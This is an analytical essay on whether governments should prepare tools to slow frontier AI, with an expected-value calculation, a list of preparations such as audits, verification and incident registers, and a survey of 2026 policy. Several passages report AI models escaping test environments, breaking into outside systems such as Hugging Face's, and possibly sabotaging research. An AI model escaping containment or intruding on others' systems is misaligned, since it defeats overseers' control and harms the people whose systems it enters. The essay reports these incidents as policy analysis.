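Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, signed the July statement despite expecting any attempt to pace AI to be "extremely difficult" and thinking a careless one could do more harm than good. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Sawyer reasons that if somebody is going to try to slow AI, following a carefully researched plan would be better than improvising one in a crisis.

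Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, similarly calls pacing a heavy-handed measure that the world may never need but that "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Song argues that governments should start building the means to slow AI now, but use them only with great caution, rigorous evidence and broad international agreement.

Song's argument depends on how likely the world is to need a slowdown, while Sawyer's depends only on how likely someone is to attempt one. A person who thought every slowdown would be a mistake could still accept Sawyer's argument, because a planned slowdown might do less damage than an improvised one.

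Together, the two comments make an argument with four premises:

1. The world may need to slow AI, and nobody knows when.
2. A prepared slowdown would go better than an improvised one.
3. Preparation takes longer than a crisis would allow.
4. The improvement is worth more than preparation costs, including the risk that somebody misuses the tools.

The second premise has some support from 2026, when the government's hurried order against Anthropic's models went worse than the freeze Anthropic had planned for itself. The third is only partly true, since the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already slow American companies, though preparing would make this easier and more effective. Song's warning that without tools "there will be no choice at all" is therefore too strong for a domestic slowdown. It is more accurate for a deal with China, because many of the checks that would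 let chips keep running still need years of engineering.

### A rough calculation

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, another signatory, calls having the option to slow down a "no-brainer". He is right only if the fourth premise holds, and a formula shows what that depends on.

Let *p* be the chance that the world will need a slowdown, and *V* the value of that slowdown. *C* is the cost of preparing, *H* is the harm of a needless or abusive slowdown, and *q* is the amount by which preparing raises the chance of one. Preparing is worthwhile if

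*p* × (*V* when ready − *V* when unready) > *C* + *q* × *H*

The benefits and drawbacks of preparing must be in the same unit to be compared, here percentage points of extinction risk. Suppose that if the world does need a slowdown, the risk is 20% without one, 16% with an improvised one, and 10% with a well-prepared one. Preparing would then reduce the risk by 6 points. If there is a 30% chance that the world will need a slowdown, preparing reduces the risk by 1.8 points on average.

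Now suppose preparing does 0.1 points of harm in itself and adds a 5% chance of a needless or abusive slowdown. If such a slowdown would be a tenth as bad as extinction, its harm is 10 points. The total expected harm is 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.6 points, a third of the benefit.

These numbers are invented, so it is more useful to know how far each could move before the answer changed:

| Quantity | In the example | Preparing stops being worthwhile, other things equal |
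|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world will need a slowdown | 30% | Below 10% |
| Value of being ready | 6 points | Below 2 points |
| Cost of preparing | 0.1 points | Above 1.3 points |
| Added chance of a needless or abusive slowdown | 5% | Above 17% |
| Harm of such a slowdown | 10 points | Above 34 points |

The cost of preparing hardly affects the result. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so even if $10 billion spent on preparation could have saved 10,000 lives elsewhere, that would amount to about 0.0001 points. At the current death rate, a needless year's delay accounts for at most 0.75 points, so most of the 10 points represents abuse, such as officials using the power to entrench themselves.

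The size of the danger from AI matters much more. If the risk starts at 2% instead of 20% and slowdowns cut it by the same proportions, being ready is worth only 0.6 points, and preparing gains 0.18 points. Belrose, who put the risk from failed alignment at 1–2%, could accept all the other numbers in the example and still oppose preparing.

The formula also holds only if officials would use the tools when they were needed. Song's condition of broad international agreement is demanding, and governments might not meet it in time. If they acted in only half the cases where they should, the benefit would fall from 1.8 points to 0.9. If half of those cases also arose before the preparations were finished, it would fall to 0.45, which is less than the cost. A plan that takes five years to build and needs every major power's consent may not be worth much, even if each part is sensible.

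Sawyer's version of the argument adds a benefit that the formula leaves out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will slow AI needlessly whether or not anyone has prepared, and that preparation would cut the harm from 10 points to 5. This adds one point to the benefit, which would outweigh the 0.6-point downside of preparing even for someone who thought the world would never need a slowdown. Belrose would probably reply that preparation could increase the harm, because a competent enforcer can be more dangerous than a clumsy one, though whether it does depends on what people prepare.

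### Would governments use the tools just because they had them?

A government that has trained inspectors and the legal power to stop AI training will be tempted to use them, partly because it will have staff whose jobs depend on both. Grace hopes that a first pause would make a second easier, but anyone who thinks the first would be a mistake has reason to worry that it would.

But *q* is only the chance of misuse that preparation adds, and officials can already misuse the powers they have. In June the US government cut off users' access to two of Anthropic's models with almost no visible preparation. If preparation included clear limits on those powers, a requirement to give written reasons, and quick access to a judge, it could make misuse less likely than it is now, which would make *q* negative.

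The danger also differs from one tool to another. A law that lets an agency block a training run gives it a power that compute records and hotlines don't, so it makes more sense to weigh each preparation separately. There is little risk of abuse in building ways to find out what companies are doing, but governments should be more careful about granting the power to stop them.

### Would preparing take the place of acting?

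Nate Soares has the opposite worry. In a line-by-line critique that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares objects that the statement's mild language about security measures and oversight makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. Soares would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", but was still glad that the statement existed.

If the danger is already here, preparing first has a downside because it delays the slowdown. Suppose an improvised slowdown today would reduce the risk by 4 points, and a prepared one next year would reduce it by 10. Waiting is better unless there is more than a 60% chance that next year will be too late. Soares may well think the chance is that high. However, governments can start with a simple limit, like the moderate pilot that the AI Futures Project wanted in August, and improve it while it is in force.

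So far the companies have done more than prepare. Amodei signed a request for the option to slow AI development in July, then called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

Events in Washington give Soares more reason to worry. After six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as if it had solved the problem and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A weak measure can make a stronger one harder to pass if politicians can point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

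### Would it take people away from safety research?

Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, who also signed, wrote that fewer than 10,000 people in the world work full time on reducing AI's risks. If all 10,000 together reduce the risk of extinction by 5 points, moving 200 of them (2%) to preparation would raise the risk by about 0.1 points, the figure in the example. Preparation would have to take about a quarter of the 10,000 before the added risk alone made it not worth doing.

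Preparing to slow AI is unlikely to draw many people away from alignment research. Lawyers, diplomats and chip engineers can do much of the work, and few of them would otherwise study alignment. Evaluators are the exception, because someone who can tell whether a model is likely to sabotage research could also work on preventing it. Few people have this skill, and AI companies, governments and nonprofits all want to hire them.

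Some preparations would also improve safety without any slowdown. Companies that report accidents and let outsiders check their safeguards are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. These measures could be worthwhile even if *p* were zero.

### Would rivals see it as weakness?

Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed the statement but wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. If China took American preparations as a sign that a slowdown was coming, it might speed up or stockpile chips to use when the Americans stopped.

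The evidence from September suggests that China distinguishes between preparing and slowing. Its officials attacked Amodei's plan, which would also have tightened controls on chip exports. Two weeks later, China agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A reporting channel is easy to accept, though, and China might respond very differently to American inspectors with the power to limit research.

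Preparation can also send a useful signal. If governments are in something like a stag hunt, each may be racing only because it expects the other to. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thinks coordination becomes possible once people in both countries can see that the other side also wants to slow down.

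The United States would look less vulnerable if it stayed ready to speed up again, as Kennedy stayed ready to resume nuclear tests in 1963. For AI, this would mean deciding in advance what evidence of foreign progress would justify loosening a limit, and who would judge that evidence.

### What should governments prepare?

Policy analyst Tim Fist, whom Mowshowitz cites, would first improve the government's ability to monitor AI development and its enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees but warns against doing only those things, because diplomacy takes time. More generally, it makes sense to start early on whatever takes longest to build.

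**Trial runs of small limits** would show whether a rule stops the work it is meant to stop. When the US government paused risky virus research in 2014, it discovered only afterwards that its definition also covered useful vaccine studies. A small limit on AI would expose mistakes like this while doing little damage. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. A cap of 60% would take away a sixteenth of that, and under the square-root rule the company would work only about 3% slower. It would still have to log its work, sort safety research from capabilities research and show an auditor the results. But a company has little reason to cheat on such a loose limit, so the trial would reveal much more about whether these procedures work than about whether companies would cheat on a stricter one.

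A government could also hold drills, timing how long a company takes to stop all its capabilities research and restart it safely. A two-day drill every year would take up about half a percent of the company's research time.

**Vetted auditors** would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Independent auditors with access to the models might have compared Fable with weaker models before the June order, instead of leaving Anthropic to do it afterwards. Governments need to vet auditors for security as well as competence, because an auditor who works with several companies will know secrets that each wants to keep from the others.

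**Verification technology** would keep an international deal from collapsing through suspicion, as the nuclear test-ban talks did when governments couldn't tell explosions from earthquakes. Without it, governments would have to shut down most of their AI chips because they couldn't confirm what the chips were doing. It has some of the longest lead times on the list. Verification tools such as network taps also don't give officials the power to order anyone to stop.

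**Shared incident data** would help governments avoid acting too late or for the wrong reason. If Hugging Face had filed details of the break-in in a shared register, OpenAI might have realised sooner that its own models were responsible. Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of their models getting out of test environments or into other people's systems. Officials could use a register of all such cases, including near misses that companies don't announce, to tell whether these accidents were becoming more common and more serious.

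**Legal authority** would let companies coordinate without antitrust suits and give judges a definite standard to apply if an official overstepped. Amodei wants the law to set out how an agency may block a model, so that decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Parekh points out that under Amodei's plan an agency could stop a company from training a model even without immediate danger, which comes close to requiring a licence to train. This preparation carries the greatest risk of abuse of the six and most needs an expiry date.

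**Diplomatic channels** would make it less likely that one country mistook an accident for an attack. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company during a test, the White House would want to hear from Beijing within hours. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly before such a crisis happens. Officials who already knew each other would also have a better chance of negotiating a slowdown quickly.

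### What had governments done by December 2026?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, deals mainly with auditing. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to use it.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. According to Mascellino, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of protection:

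1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could be useful groundwork for a slowdown. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, and each company's reports go to its own board. The accord has no legal force, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Internal controls are of little use if executives can ignore them, and on the day of the signing, Basu reports,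 *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The United States and China announced their incident channel in late September, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are nearly identical. The two countries also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a memorandum about military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations last.

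Progress since then has been slow. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that on 12 November the two countries were still developing the channel, though they also planned to exchange good practices for testing models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. Five days later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls matter more to a slowdown than the channel does. Trump and Xi had a warm meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November but left those disputes unresolved, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness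 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with Democratic support. It is a narrower, stand-alone version of part of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require frontier developers to report serious incidents, assess catastrophic risks and accept independent audits, with stricter duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors' description covers auditors and incident data but includes no power to slow developers down.

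*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. They would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

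California has gone furthest towards an actual limit. It already has a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, and is considering SB 27's research cap and waiting period, as well as a power to order emergency shutdowns. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules, and an earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress replaced California's limits with audits alone, the country would be less ready to slow AI than before. Amodei's proposal avoids this by letting states set stricter rules than the federal law.

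The companies don't agree on who should enforce a limit. On the day Amodei published his legislative principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that the proposal included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

The Trump administration doesn't want a strong law. In November, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's dangers needed careful management. Yet his administration suspended Anthropic's models in June and restricted the release of GPT-5.6. If it opposes permanent rules but intervenes when something alarms it, the next attempt to slow AI could be the kind of improvised reaction that Sawyer hoped to prevent.
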